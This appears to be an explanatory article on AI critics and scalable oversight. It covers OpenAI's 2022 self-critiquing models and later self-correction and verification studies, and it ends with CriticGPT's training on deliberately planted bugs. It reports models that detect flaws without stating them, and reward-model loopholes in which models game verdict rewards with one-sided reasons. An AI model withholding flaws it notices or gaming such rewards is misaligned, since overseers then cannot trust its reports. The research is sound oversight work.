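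Another difficulty, according to Saunders and colleagues, is that labelers may want different things from a summary, so there may be no answer that all of them would leave uncriticised. They suggest critics might still help, since labelers could pick out the critiques that matter to them without having to find them all. They did not compare critiques with other kinds of help, such as explanations of why an answer is right. They also did not train a summarizer on the assisted ratings, so they left open whether helping labelers find more flaws leads to a better model.

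Testing critics on harder material requires difficult answers whose flaws experts have already identified. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) describes the 2022 tasks as relatively simple and offers five datasets of such answers, covering medicine, mathematics, science, coding and the constructed language Lojban. Each contains long solutions that experts have either confirmed as correct or marked with specific errors. The paper argues that most studies of scalable oversight had checked only whether a judge correctly rejected a bad answer. A judge can do that for the wrong reason, which gives less reason to expect success on the next problem. The 2022 experiment was ahead of much of the later work on this point, because labelers got credit for a planted flaw only if they named it.

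## Can a model find the flaws in its own answers?

OpenAI's 2022 critic could often point out flaws in its own summaries. Larger models were better at this than smaller ones, even though their summaries were harder to criticise. It was less clear that critiques helped a model revise its work. Later studies found that simply asking a model to correct its reasoning often made the results worse. Self-correction works much better when answers are easy to check, or when developers train a model to criticise.

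### Why a model might recognise its own mistake

Saunders and colleagues ask why a model would make an error it can recognise, and answer that recognising an error is easier than avoiding it. This is the P and NP argument again, applied to one model that both writes the answer and critiques it.

That explanation suits problems that take a lot of computation to solve and little to check. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) distinguish these from factual questions, where there is nothing to compute, and from matters of taste. They suggest that facts are easier to recognize than to produce partly because recognition only requires choosing between "yes" and "no", while producing a name requires getting a whole sequence of tokens right. They fine-tuned eight open models on invented facts, such as the cure for an imaginary disease. The models consistently learned to tell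 whether a proposed answer was correct before they could produce it.

A model can be better at recognising answers than at producing them and still accept wrong ones. When Davidson and colleagues replaced a fact with a new one and trained the models further, the models gave the new answer but often kept accepting the old one.

### Larger models were better self-critics

As models improve, they become better critics, but the mistakes in their answers also become subtler. If the mistakes became subtle faster than the critics improved, critics would stop helping when labelers needed them most. Saunders and colleagues therefore measured how often a model could write a helpful critique of its own poor answers.

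OpenAI's 2022 paper compared five models. Because they differed in pretraining data and other ways besides size, the paper ranked them by fine-tuning loss instead of parameter count. This loss measures how badly a model predicts what labelers wrote in examples held out from training, so a lower loss means a more capable model. Among the directly comparable models, those with more parameters had lower losses. In the paper's results, "larger" is shorthand for "lower loss".

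More capable models wrote answers that were harder to criticise. The share of answers in which labelers found no flaw rose from under 15% for the weakest models to over 30% for the best. When the team had the models criticise each other's answers, each critic also did worse on answers from more capable models. But when the models criticised their own answers, the more capable ones wrote helpful critiques more often. This held even when the team included the answers in which labelers found no flaw.

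These figures depend on which flaws labelers could find, and they may have missed flaws in some of the best models' answers that they judged flawless. The training data also contained more critiques of answers from larger models, which could have favoured the larger critics, though Saunders and colleagues believed this effect was minimal.

On the synthetic tasks, where a program did the judging, self-critiques of wrong answers generally became more accurate with scale, but the trend was less clear than for summaries. Saunders and colleagues wrote that they had no strong reason to believe the trend was fundamental. They also didn't know whether it would hold if both the answering model and the critic were trained with reinforcement learning.

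*Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) looked for a similar trend in models that had only been pretrained. Each model wrote 128 answers to every maths problem and scored them, and the researchers measured how much accuracy rose when they kept only the answers with good scores. The absolute gain showed no clear trend with pretraining compute. The relative gain, the share of the possible improvement that a model achieved, rose steadily with compute under some scoring methods. For example, going from 90% to 92% is a smaller absolute gain than going from 50% to 55%, but a larger relative one (20% against 10%). The 2022 result for flawed answers is also relative, since it is the share of them that received a helpful critique. Larger models may therefore catch a larger share of their mistakes without gaining more accuracy.

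### Revising with and without critiques

A critique that labelers find helpful may still not help the model. To test this, Saunders and colleagues compared conditional refinement, which uses a critique, with direct refinement, which doesn't. The model could keep its original answer if it gave that answer a better critiqueability score than the refinement.

Critiques helped only when the team selected them by best-of-N sampling, in which the model wrote N critiques and the team kept the one with the highest helpfulness score. Revisions based on these critiques appeared to beat single direct revisions, and sampling more critiques seemed to help further, though the results were noisy.

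Small models gained little or nothing from either kind of revision. When the team took away the option of keeping the original answer, these models were exceptionally bad at revising from critiques. Song and colleagues likewise found that the smallest models couldn't improve their results by checking them. *Teaching Large Reasoning Models Effective Reflection* (2026) found that models with 1.5 billion parameters still benefited only slightly from training on their own critiques.

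The case for critiques looks weaker after accounting for computation. Writing eight critiques, choosing one and revising the answer takes roughly as much computation as writing eight new answers and keeping the one with the best critiqueability score, and the two methods did about equally well. Making eight direct revisions of the same answer and keeping the best appeared to work better than revising from critiques. The paper lists among its contributions that revising with selected critiques improved on direct revision, but that comparison gave direct revision only one attempt.

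The model's ability to recognise a good answer was clearly useful, since all these methods relied on its scores. Describing the flaw in words may have added no further benefit. That possibility matters less for OpenAI's original purpose, because a labeler can check a written critique against the passage but can do little with a score alone.

### When self-correction makes answers worse

The best-known negative result came a year later. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked four models to answer questions, review their answers and then answer again, without outside information such as the correct answer or a search result. After two rounds, every model was less accurate on every benchmark it was tested on. On grade-school maths problems, GPT-4 fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round and 89.0% after two, and Llama 2 fell from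 62.0% to 36.5% over both rounds. GPT-4 was tested on a sample of only 200 questions, so its drop amounts to 13 questions.

Earlier studies had reported large gains from the same procedure. Huang and colleagues showed that these gains depended on using the correct answers to decide when to stop, so a model never had the chance to change a correct answer. With this help, GPT-3.5's score on the maths problems rose from 75.9% to 84.3%. Without it, the score fell to 74.7%, because the model's changes spoiled right answers more often than they corrected wrong ones. Huang and colleagues concluded that the models couldn't properly judge their own reasoning.

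This is consistent with the 2022 result from Saunders and colleagues, who measured how often a poor answer received a helpful critique. A model can do well on that measure and still lose accuracy overall by inventing flaws in good answers and acting on them. A labeler can reject an invented flaw, but in the experiments by Huang and colleagues, nobody checked the critique before the model revised its answer.

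A model's bad feedback on its own answer can be worse than no feedback. In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026), GPT-3.5 corrected 26.8% of its errors unaided, but only 15.5% when given its own guess about where the error was. The strongest of the study's three models, which answered 94% of the questions correctly, corrected the smallest share of its errors, 16.7%, presumably because its few errors were the hard ones. Some measured changes have nothing to do with reasoning. *The Calibration Floor* (2026) found that in small and mid-sized models, almost the whole swing between apparent gains and losses came from whether the grading software could read the answer's format.

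### Errors that models can correct but don't

A model may fail to correct an error because it can't see it or because it doesn't look. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, separated these explanations by placing the same error either in the user's message or in the model's own unfinished response. He defined the blind spot as

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's response / accuracy with the error in the user's message)

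A model's blind spot is the percentage drop in its recovery rate when errors appear to be its own instead of the user's. If a model recovers from 80% of errors that appear to come from the user but only 20% of those that appear to be its own, its blind spot is 1 − 20/80 = 75%. The average across 14 open models was 64.5%. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3%, without any training.

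Tsui traces the blind spot to the examples developers use to fine-tune models. In common datasets, the typical example contains no word such as "Wait" or "However" to introduce a correction. People usually write finished answers, so models trained to imitate them get few examples of someone correcting a mistake. Fine-tuning on 5,306 examples with corrections reduced the blind spot by 76.0%. OpenAI's team similarly nudged its 2022 critic toward finding flaws by supplying "Yes" before each critique.

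But Tsui or others had supplied most of these errors, and models have more trouble seeing the errors they make naturally. When Tsui showed models their own real mistakes as if the user had made them, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8%. This is also a reason for caution about more optimistic results from inserted errors. *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (Silver, Sun and colleagues, 2025) found that open models recovered from inserted errors more robustly than the literature had suggested. The models sometimes recovered without acknowledging the error, which improves the answer but gives a labeler nothing to check.

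### What changed with reasoning models

Reasoning models, which learn through reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering, often check themselves along the way. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, tested whether a separate check still helps. They had 37 models solve problems from nine benchmarks and judge solutions as correct or incorrect. Their measure was

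gain = share of accepted solutions that are correct − share of all solutions that are correct

For example, if 60% of a model's solutions are correct, and 75% of the solutions it accepts are correct, the gain is 15 percentage points. Accuracy would improve by about that much if the model generated new solutions until it accepted one.

Models gained least from checking their own solutions, and the strongest reasoning models gained very little. Lu and colleagues suspect that these models had already checked their work. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of solutions by Qwen3 models and 73% by DeepSeek models, but in only 1–2% by two older model families.

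Lu and colleagues compared Qwen models before and after reinforcement learning. After training, the models were much better at solving problems but accepted a larger share of their own wrong solutions. They also became more useful for checking solutions from other model families. *Verification Mirage* (2026) reports a related bias on questions about medical images. All six models accepted their own wrong answers more readily than those of other models.

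This is the closest later evidence on whether the 2022 trend would hold under reinforcement learning, and it suggests that models can get better at solving problems without getting better at finding the mistakes that remain. The test is indirect, because the models gave verdicts instead of written critiques and weren't specially trained as critics.

The type of task also matters. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) ran a test like that of Huang and colleagues, with five newer models and different tasks. On logic puzzles like the 3-SAT problems of 2022, having the models review their answers removed 66% of the errors on average. DeepSeek V3.1's accuracy rose from 78.6% to 92.7%. Revision made a correct answer wrong in at most 2.1% of cases. On multiple-choice reasoning questions, the change in accuracy ranged from a loss of about one percentage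 point to a gain of about six, and one model made correct answers wrong in 13.25% of cases.

The broad conclusion in the 2023 paper's title therefore no longer holds. Stav and colleagues didn't repeat the maths benchmark from 2023, so it's unclear how much of the change is due to the tasks and how much to better models. Their results also don't show that written critiques help, because on the logic puzzles, where the gains were largest, the models revised their answers without writing a critique first. The study didn't test whether using the same computation for several fresh attempts would have worked as well.

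### Training a model to criticise

Researchers can also use reinforcement learning to train the critic. Xie, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning*, started with two copies of a coding model. One wrote programs and stayed unchanged. The other criticised them, and earned a reward if the first copy's revised program passed a set of tests. The critic couldn't run the tests when writing a critique.

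The results below are for difficult programming-contest problems. All figures are percentages of all programs.

| Method | Correct at the end | Wrong made right | Right made wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No revision | 7.88 | – | – |
| Critique by the untrained model | 8.36 | 2.30 | 1.82 |
| Critic after supervised fine-tuning | 8.36 | 3.52 | 3.03 |
| Critic after reinforcement learning | 11.76 | 4.73 | 0.85 |
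| The same critic, three rounds | 15.15 | 8.12 | 0.85 |

Supervised fine-tuning repaired more programs but also broke more, so it brought no overall gain. Reinforcement learning improved both figures, which supports Saunders and colleagues' suspicion that imitation alone had left their critic under-optimised. The trained critic also helped a stronger model, GPT-4o, whose success rate rose from 20.61% to 23.03% after one revision, while GPT-4o's own critiques raised it only to 20.97%. The comparison between critics is fair because each used the same number of steps, but comparing three rounds of critique with a single unrevised attempt is less fair because the single attempt uses less compute.

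Programs come with tests, and mathematical proofs usually don't. For DeepSeekMath-V2, Shao and colleagues used their trained verifier to supply the reward instead. Before this training, the model that wrote the proofs tended to declare its own work correct even when the verifier easily found flaws. The researchers then had it assess each proof it wrote, and rewarded it as follows:

reward = 0.76 × quality of the proof + 0.24 × quality of the self-assessment

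A model that writes a worthless proof and calls it perfect gets a reward of 0. If it accurately describes the proof's flaws, it gets up to 0.24, and if it writes a correct proof and assesses it accurately, it gets 1. The model therefore has an incentive to admit the flaws in a failed proof, and a stronger incentive to fix them.

After training, the model could improve its proofs by repeatedly criticising and revising them. On problems shortlisted for the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, its average score rose substantially as the researchers allowed it more attempts in a row, up to eight. Their own verifier awarded those scores, and it could have missed the same flaws as the model. For the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, the model wrote and checked many proofs of each problem. Human experts gave its work 118 points out of 120, compared with 90 for the best human contestant.

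## Do models notice flaws that they do not state?

OpenAI's 2022 critic was better at telling which of two summaries was worse than at stating a flaw that a person could confirm. OpenAI concluded that the model "knew" about problems it didn't mention. In 2024, the company's critics often caught bugs that a model trained only to detect bugs had missed, which made the 2022 conclusion less certain. Later research suggests that some of the gap has another explanation, because models can reach the right verdict for the wrong reasons, without having noticed the real flaw.

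### Generation, discrimination and critique

Saunders and colleagues compared three abilities: writing an answer (generation, or G), telling whether an answer is flawed (discrimination, or D) and stating the flaw (critique, or C). They measured all three on the same scale, so they could subtract one score from another.

| Gap | Calculation | What a positive gap suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Generator–discriminator | D − G | The model can tell when its own answers are poor |
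| Generator–critique | C − G | The model's critiques help people pick out its better answers |
| Discriminator–critique | D − C | The model can tell that an answer is poor without stating a flaw that a person accepts |

"Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators" (2022) predicts that the gaps between a model's abilities to generate answers, judge them and critique them will depend on the task. People can tell cats from dogs at a glance, for example, but find it hard to explain why a particular photo of a cat doesn't show a dog. Either generation or critique can be the harder task. Criticising the plot of a story is easier than writing a good one, but someone who smiles well in photos may be unable to say why another person's smile looks fake.

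### Why an unstated flaw matters

A critic can help a labeler only with the flaws it states. If a model gives the faulty median function from the start of this account a high critiqueability score but criticizes only its variable names, the labeler learns nothing about the bug. OpenAI considered it particularly important that critics state the flaws they notice when they help supervise models that might try to mislead people or hide information, since an equally capable assistant could point out what people miss.

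Developers could train directly on the discriminator's score instead, but the discriminator learns from labelers and misses the flaws they miss. Saunders and colleagues imagine a common security vulnerability that nobody has discovered. Labelers would mark the vulnerable code as safe, and the discriminator would learn to approve it. A critic might still describe the vulnerability if labelers would recognise it from the description. Critiques could therefore be a better guide than the discriminator on hard tasks, even though the discriminator does better where the labels are good.

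The generator–critique gap matters for training too. If a model can write some good answers but can't explain what is wrong with its worse ones, people who rely on its critiques will reward both. Training will then favour answers that look good over better ones.

### Measuring the gaps by choosing answers

The method uses each ability to choose between answers. The model writes N answers to the same question. G is the quality of an average answer. For D, the researchers keep the answer with the lowest critiqueability score. For C, the model also writes a critique of each answer, a person judges how severe each critique is, and the researchers keep the answer whose critique is least severe. A critique that the person rejects counts as the least severe.

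Suppose the model writes the faulty median function and a correct one, with critiqueability scores of 0.8 and 0.3. D picks the correct function because its score is lower. If the critic complains about variable names in both functions, and the person finds the complaints equally trivial, C's choice is random. Over many questions, cases like this produce a positive discriminator–critique gap.

The main experiments used two answers per question. One measure of success was the win rate: how often people preferred the chosen answer to one picked at random. Suppose the selection is perfect and the random pick comes from the same two answers. Half the time it is the same answer, which is a tie and counts as half a win. The other half of the time it is the worse answer, and the chosen one wins:

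win rate = ½ × ½ + ½ × 1 = 75%

With N answers, the random pick is the same answer with probability 1/N, so the formula becomes:

win rate = 1/N × ½ + (1 − 1/N) × 1 = 1 − 1/(2N)

For eight answers, the maximum win rate is 93.75%. Choosing at random gives 50% for any number of answers. With two answers, perfect selection is therefore only 25 percentage points better than random selection, and a selector that finds the better answer 70% of the time has a win rate of 60%. Small gaps in win rate can reflect substantial differences in ability, but they are also hard to distinguish from noise.

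A discriminator could do well on plain accuracy across different questions just by recognising the hard ones, on which most answers are flawed. Comparing answers to the same question avoids this problem. It also needs no cut-off score, which would be hard to set fairly because the stronger models wrote flawless answers more often.

### What OpenAI found in 2022

Choosing answers by D or by C gave better results than not choosing, except when the model couldn't do the task. On summaries, D was better than C by roughly the same amount for weak and strong models. Saunders and colleagues looked for signs that critiques were catching up with discrimination as models improved, and found no clear trend.

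On the synthetic tasks, where a program checked the answers and critiques, D was better on the logic puzzles (3-SAT), but C was better on addition and the RACE reading questions. C was also better on alphabetizing, according to an appendix. With larger models, the discriminator–critique gap seemed to fall on most of these tasks and rise on RACE. Saunders and colleagues concluded that the gaps depend on the task, and expected the discriminator–critique gap to be harder to close on difficult, realistic tasks.

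### How critiques can beat the discriminator

A negative gap seems strange, since a model that can state the flaw in an answer should also be able to tell that the answer is flawed. It results partly from how the gap is measured. A person or program checks each critique before it counts, but nobody checks the discriminator's score, so the critic can offer low-confidence critiques without a penalty for invalid ones.

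A RACE example with two questions and four options per question shows how much this can help. Suppose one answer sheet is entirely right and the other has one mistake. A critique must name a question and give a different answer to it, so there are six possible critiques of each sheet. A critic that picks one at random hits the actual mistake one time in six. It never hits a mistake on the correct sheet, because there is none. If neither critique is valid, C has to guess, so it picks the correct sheet with probability

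1/6 + 5/6 × 1/2 ≈ 58%

This critic cannot tell which answers are wrong, yet it beats a discriminator that guesses, which would be right 50% of the time. Saunders and colleagues suspected that the negative gaps would disappear if the model's own helpfulness score replaced the outside check, but they didn't test this. They also considered the check a real benefit of human involvement, since a labeler who uses a critic in practice can also reject its bad suggestions. A second possible reason is that writing a critique gives the model more computation, which may help it work out whether the answer is flawed.

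On summaries, C did worse than D even with the help of a human check. This advantage would have made the positive gap look smaller, so it did not cause the gap.

### Eight critiques and a two-step debate

A single critique may not mention the most important flaw, so Saunders and colleagues had the model write eight critiques of each summary. In one variant, a person saw only the critique with the highest helpfulness score. In another, the person saw all eight and judged the summary by the most severe valid one. Both variants worked better than a single unselected critique. Showing all eight worked best, but still seemed to fall short of the discriminator.

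"Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators" also describes variants that used only the helpfulness score, without a person, to judge how bad a critique made an answer look. With one critique per answer, this seemed to work about as well as using a person, but the results were noisy, and it was unclear whether choosing the best of eight critiques helped.

The variants without a person resemble a two-step debate (an answer and one objection) judged by the helpfulness score. Saunders and colleagues tested this idea on the pairs of honest and misleading summaries from their experiment with labelers. They had the model write N critiques of each summary, then picked as honest the summary whose best critique had the lower helpfulness score. They compared this method with a direct discriminator, which picked the summary with the lower critiqueability score. The critique method became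 more accurate with more critiques, but it never matched the discriminator and appeared to level off below it.

The researchers already knew which summary was misleading, so this test didn't depend on labelers noticing the flaws. It was also unusually unfavorable to critiques. The helpfulness score doesn't measure severity, so a valid complaint about a minor omission can score as high as one about a serious error. There was little reason to expect the labels used to train the discriminator to be systematically wrong on such an easy task, so debate may have had little to correct. Saunders and colleagues thought debate might still work with larger models.

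A later result suggests that the weak point was judging critiques. For DeepSeekMath-V2, Shao and colleagues generated many analyses of each mathematical proof and had their checking model assess them. If enough of the analyses that gave the lowest score passed this check, the proof received that score. If no analysis found a genuine problem, the proof counted as correct. The researchers sent unclear cases to experts or discarded them. In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced human labels entirely, and its labels agreed well with experts' judgments in quality checks. Unlike the 2022 critic, this system had a checker trained specifically on experts' ratings of such analyses.

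### CriticGPT's discriminators

McAleese and colleagues returned to the question in 2024 by training discriminators to predict whether labelers had planted a bug in a piece of code. The training data consisted of pairs of good and bad code, including a large amount of extra code from other sources. Training the discriminators was also a way to check that the planted bugs had no obvious giveaways. Small models were poor at detecting the bugs, and performance improved smoothly with scale.

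The discriminators' scores predicted critics' performance poorly. In the 10% of cases where the largest discriminator was most confidently wrong, critics still caught the inserted bug about 54% of the time. If the discriminator's score had captured everything the model could detect, critics should have failed on nearly all of these cases. McAleese and colleagues tentatively concluded that training a discriminator was not enough to extract "what the model knows", and left the gap to future work.

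The 54% doesn't show that critics were better overall, because the researchers selected cases where the discriminator had failed. A full comparison would also need to measure how often the discriminator flags bugs that critics miss. The two tasks also differed. A critic could list several problems and succeeded if one of them was the inserted bug, while the discriminator had to give one verdict on the whole program and separate tampered code from original code that could have its own bugs. Still, the result is a serious problem for the 2022 method. If critics can find flaws that a discriminator misses, the discriminator's score is not an upper limit on what critics could state, and even a gap of zero wouldn't show that a model reports every flaw it can detect.

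### Does a gap reveal hidden knowledge?

The positive gap on summaries has several other possible explanations. Saunders and colleagues suggest that the discriminator may recognise a particular labeler's writing style and have learned that this labeler's answers tend to have flaws. It would then predict well without having found any flaw. The synthetic tasks have no such cues, so this explanation can't account for the gap on 3-SAT.

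Noise may also have favoured the discriminator. Random errors in its many training labels could partly cancel out, whereas C depended on one person's severity rating for each critique. A critic could state the right flaw and still lose because the labeler underrated it. The final quality ratings also came from labelers like those whose judgments the discriminator had learned to predict, so it would get credit for reproducing any bias they shared.

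A lack of computation is a less likely explanation for the gap, because the critic uses more computation to write a sentence than the discriminator uses to produce a single-token score. The gap narrowed when the model wrote eight critiques, so in some cases it could state the flaw but hadn't done so on the first attempt. OpenAI describes the problems missing from critiques as ones that models "can't or don't articulate", which covers both possibilities.

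Sometimes a model doesn't mention a flaw because nobody has asked it to look for one. *Don't Take the Premise for Granted* (2025) tested whether models point out false assumptions in a question. Most models rarely did so unprompted, and OpenAI's o4-mini, a reasoning model, did so in only 4.0% of cases. The rates were much higher when the instructions told models to check for errors. The lack of a request can't explain the 2022 gap, because OpenAI forced its critic to write a critique every time.

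Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, tested more directly for knowledge that models don't express. They asked three small open models about 1,700 factual questions, such as who wrote a particular book, and collected 1,000 answers to each. They defined a model's knowledge of a fact as

knowledge = pairs in which the correct answer scores higher / all pairs of a correct and an incorrect answer

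If there is one correct answer and it scores higher than three of four incorrect ones, the result is 0.75. The score can come from the model's outputs, such as the probability it gives to "True" when asked whether an answer is correct, which is similar to OpenAI's critiqueability score. It can also come from a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activations. Gekhman and colleagues say a model has hidden knowledge if this internal score ranks answers better than any score based on the model's outputs.

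The internal score was better for all three models, by 40% on average. The gap was 57% for Gemma but only 14% for Llama. In 9% of questions, the classifier ranked the correct answer above every incorrect one, although the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts. This supports OpenAI's general idea that a model can contain information that doesn't reach its outputs, and suggests that even a discriminator's score may miss some of it. But the classifier was trained on about 2,000 questions with known answers, so it could have learned cues that the model doesn't use. The study also concerns isolated facts, and recognising the right author is very different from finding a flaw in a summary.

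The generator–discriminator gap on facts also changes with training. Davidson and colleagues found that models learn to recognise a new fact before they can produce it. When they continued training the models on unrelated facts, the ability to produce the original ones collapsed, while recognition declined more slowly. They found a similar pattern when they asked GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash about share prices, basketball scores and winning lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024. The models could neither produce nor recognise facts that had received little coverage. With more coverage they could recognise them, and with still more they could do both. By analogy, a critic that detects a flaw but doesn't state it may have only partly learned to identify it. More training might then help more than trying to make the critic report the flaws it detects.

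### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

The closest recent counterpart to OpenAI's measurement is *AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which tested language models on 888 undergraduate- and doctoral-level proofs written by other models. Experts had already marked the errors. Each model had to decide whether a proof was valid and explain why. The researchers first scored the verdicts alone, then rescored them, giving credit only if the explanation also agreed with the experts' analysis. A separate model checked the explanations against that analysis, and agreed with human assessments 96.7% of the time.

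| Model | Valid proofs accepted | Invalid proofs rejected | Invalid proofs rejected for the right reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (highest setting) | 78.9% | 73.3% | 55.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78.1% | 70.6% | 55.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.0% | 49.0% | 39.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.4% | 37.9% | 35.0% |

Across the eleven models and settings in the study, the rejection rate fell by an average of 12.3 percentage points when rejections counted only if the reasons were right. Kong and colleagues interpreted this gap as a sign that some of the correct verdicts were coincidences, whereas OpenAI might have interpreted it as knowledge that the models failed to express.

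The error analysis supports this. GPT-5.5 wrongly rejected 95 valid proofs, and in 94 of these cases it treated something trivial, such as a conventional omission or a choice of notation, as a real error. A model that does this will also reject some invalid proofs over trivial points while missing the actual mistake, and those verdicts count as correct. Stricter models should therefore lose more of their correct rejections once the reasons count, and they did. Models that accepted over 90% of valid proofs lost between 8% and 22%, while the others lost between 20% and 27%.

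The study also suggests that recognising an error is not always easier than avoiding it. GPT-5.5 rarely left gaps or made faulty inferences in its own proofs compared with a weaker model, but nearly 90% of the invalid proofs it accepted contained these errors. On 31 problems that the models had to both solve and check, better provers tended to be better at rejecting invalid proofs, but their overall performance as checkers was only weakly related to how well they wrote proofs.

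### Reward models that write a critique first

Since 2024, researchers have also built reward models that write a critique before they score or compare answers, which ordinary reward models do not do. Xie and colleagues name CLoud and Critic-RM as early examples, and distinguish them from critics such as CriticGPT because the reward models produce critiques mainly as a by-product of scoring. Stating reasons before giving a verdict could, in principle, narrow the discriminator–critique gap.

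*MM-RLHF* (2025) describes a reward model of this type for systems that handle images as well as text. One part of the model writes a critique, and a second part reads the question, the answer and the critique and produces the score. The model learns to imitate reference critiques and, at the same time, to score the preferred answer higher than the other one:

score loss = −log σ(score of preferred answer − score of other answer)

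The function σ turns the difference between the scores into a probability that the first answer is better. Equal scores give a probability of 50% and a loss of 0.69. If the preferred answer scores 2 points higher, the probability is 88% and the loss is 0.13. The scoring part uses the reference critiques during training but relies on the model's own critiques after training, so a bad critique can lead to a bad score.

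*Think Twice* (2025) compared reward models on three benchmarks and found that those that write a critique before scoring don't consistently beat ordinary ones. Small models that reasoned first did worse than even the weaker ordinary ones, though the paper's own design, which makes the model examine the answers a second time, did well throughout. *RLBFF* (2025) reports that reward models that reason first are about 100 times slower than those that need only a single token.

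Reinforcement learning may also lose part of the benefit. According to *RRC* (2026), models that generate their judgments as text rank answers much better than ordinary reward models trained on the same data, but using them to score answers for reinforcement learning brings only marginal gains. Those scores are usually the probability of the verdict token, much like OpenAI's critiqueability score. Once a model has written out its reasoning, that probability often collapses and is no longer a well-calibrated measure of how good an answer is.

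A model that writes a critique also doesn't necessarily base its verdict on it. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured how many of people's reasons for preferring one response also appeared among a model's reasons. In one example, a user wanted advertisements of at most 100 characters for a product called Tips. OpenAI's o3 and the smaller o3-mini both chose the response that people preferred. o3 noticed that the other response was too long and left out the product's name, and matched three of the four human reasons. o3-mini praised emojis and clear labels, and matched none. The best of the 19 models tested matched only around 40% of human reasons.

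Training on verdicts alone made the reasons worse. The model matched 21% of human reasons, down from 25%, and the share of its own reasons that praised one response without comparing it with the other rose from 18% to 62%. Shao and colleagues had found the same loophole with proofs. Wang and colleagues closed it by multiplying the reward for the verdict by a reward for the reasons, so the model had to get both right. It then matched 37% of human reasons, and one-sided praise almost disappeared. Rewarding the reasons alone didn't work, because the model then gave verdicts that contradicted its own reasoning.

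Matching human reasons is an imperfect test, since a model may notice a real flaw that people missed, which is what critics are for. *Judging the Justification* (2026) instead assesses whether a model's reasons are valid and well supported. Its training method prefers correct verdicts to incorrect ones and, among judgments with the same verdict, the better justified one. Counting only matches also rewards long lists. *EnGRICH* (2026) therefore uses a measure that falls as a model adds reasons that people didn't give:

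F1 = 2 × matches / (model's reasons + people's reasons)

If people give four reasons and a model gives eight, three of which match, the model finds 75% of the human reasons but has an F1 of 50%.

Models trained with a reward model that gave better reasons also performed better. Wang and colleagues ran RLHF with two versions of their reward model, one trained on verdicts alone and one trained on verdicts and reasons. The model trained with the second version scored 69.1% on a creative writing benchmark, compared with 62.0% for the model trained with the first. On difficult general prompts, it scored 21.2%, compared with 19.1%.

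## How was CriticGPT trained and measured?

Labelers inserted bugs into the code samples used to train CriticGPT. They also rated critiques of those samples, so they knew of at least one bug that a good critique had to mention.

The 2022 critic was a GPT-3-style model that imitated labelers' comments on summaries. CriticGPT belongs to the GPT-4 family and comments on answers to real coding requests from ChatGPT's training data. It learned through reinforcement learning to write critiques that labelers rate highly, which can include critiques the labelers couldn't have written themselves.

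In 2022, a single model wrote both the summaries and the critiques. McAleese and colleagues used separate models for answers and critiques, but started both from the same checkpoint (a saved state of a model during training). They also kept CriticGPT's training similar to ChatGPT's, though with less computing power, to see how much difference training specifically on critiques makes.

Each critique from 2022 made a single point. CriticGPT quotes several parts of an answer and comments on each, so one of its critiques can report several problems.

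### Why code?

OpenAI expected to need critics for code in particular, because much of the alignment research it planned to hand over to models would involve programming. Better code was also useful right away, since many people already used ChatGPT to write programs, and insecure code can compromise the systems that run it. Critiques of code are also easier to judge than critiques of summaries, because labelers can usually establish whether a program crashes but may never agree on whether a summary should name the winners of a tournament.

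The team took requests and answers from ChatGPT's RLHF data and kept those where at least half the lines of the answer were Python. It then kept only the largest block of code from each answer, so the critic didn't have to find false statements in ChatGPT's explanation of the code. OpenAI had released its critiques of summaries, but it kept this dataset private because it came from data used to train the production version of ChatGPT.

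### How labelers planted bugs

In the 2022 experiment with labelers, OpenAI used misleading summaries only as a test. For CriticGPT, it also used planted flaws for training, an approach Leike had argued for. In this procedure, which the team called tampering, a labeler edited a ChatGPT answer to introduce a subtle bug, then described the bug as if they had caught it in code review.

In the paper's illustration, ChatGPT has written a function that returns n empty lists:

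```python
def n_lists(n):
    return [[] for _ in range(n)]
```

The labeler changes the second line to `return [[]] * n`. Both versions return `[[], [], []]` when n is 3, so a quick test shows no difference. But the three inner lists in the tampered version are the same list, so adding an item to one adds it to all three.

The labeler then ran a critic on the tampered code. If the critic spotted the bug, the labeler had to think of a trickier one. If the critic only complained that the name `n_lists` was not very descriptive, the labeler could submit the bug. More precisely, the critic had to miss the bug in at least one of three attempts. If it catches a bug with probability p each time, and the attempts are independent, then

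chance that the bug qualifies = 1 − p³

A bug that the critic catches 90% of the time has a 27% chance of qualifying, and one that it catches half the time has an 88% chance. The rule therefore removes many obvious bugs but keeps many that the critic sometimes finds. Those are useful for training because some sampled critiques will mention the bug and others won't, which gives the labeler a clear reason to prefer some critiques over others.

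OpenAI didn't enforce the rule strictly, but the rule still made the bugs noticeably harder for both critics and researchers to find. The team replaced the critic twice during data collection. Labelers wrote many of the bugs to get past ChatGPT and many others to get past an early version of CriticGPT.

### From rankings to a trained critic

After planting a bug, the labeler compared four critiques of the tampered code. Models had written three of them, and the fourth, the "gold critique", was the labeler's own description of the bug. Independent ratings of the same critiques showed that labelers tended to rate their own too highly. Occasionally, though, labelers judged a model's critique more helpful or more comprehensive than their own.

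The team also collected ratings for unmodified code. Dividing the paper's total token counts by its averages gives about 7,300 tampered answers, 5,700 unmodified ones, and roughly 45,000 model-written critiques across both. By this estimate, tampered code made up 56% of the answers, although the paper describes it as the source of the "large majority" of the training data.

OpenAI next trained a reward model to predict the labelers' overall rankings of critiques. The training data included all the critique comparisons and as much of ChatGPT's ordinary comparison data as the computing budget allowed. OpenAI told labelers to favour critiques that were accurate, comprehensive and concise, and to mark down nitpicks (true but unimportant complaints). The labelers therefore partly decided how to weigh missed bugs against false alarms, and the reward model learned from their decisions.

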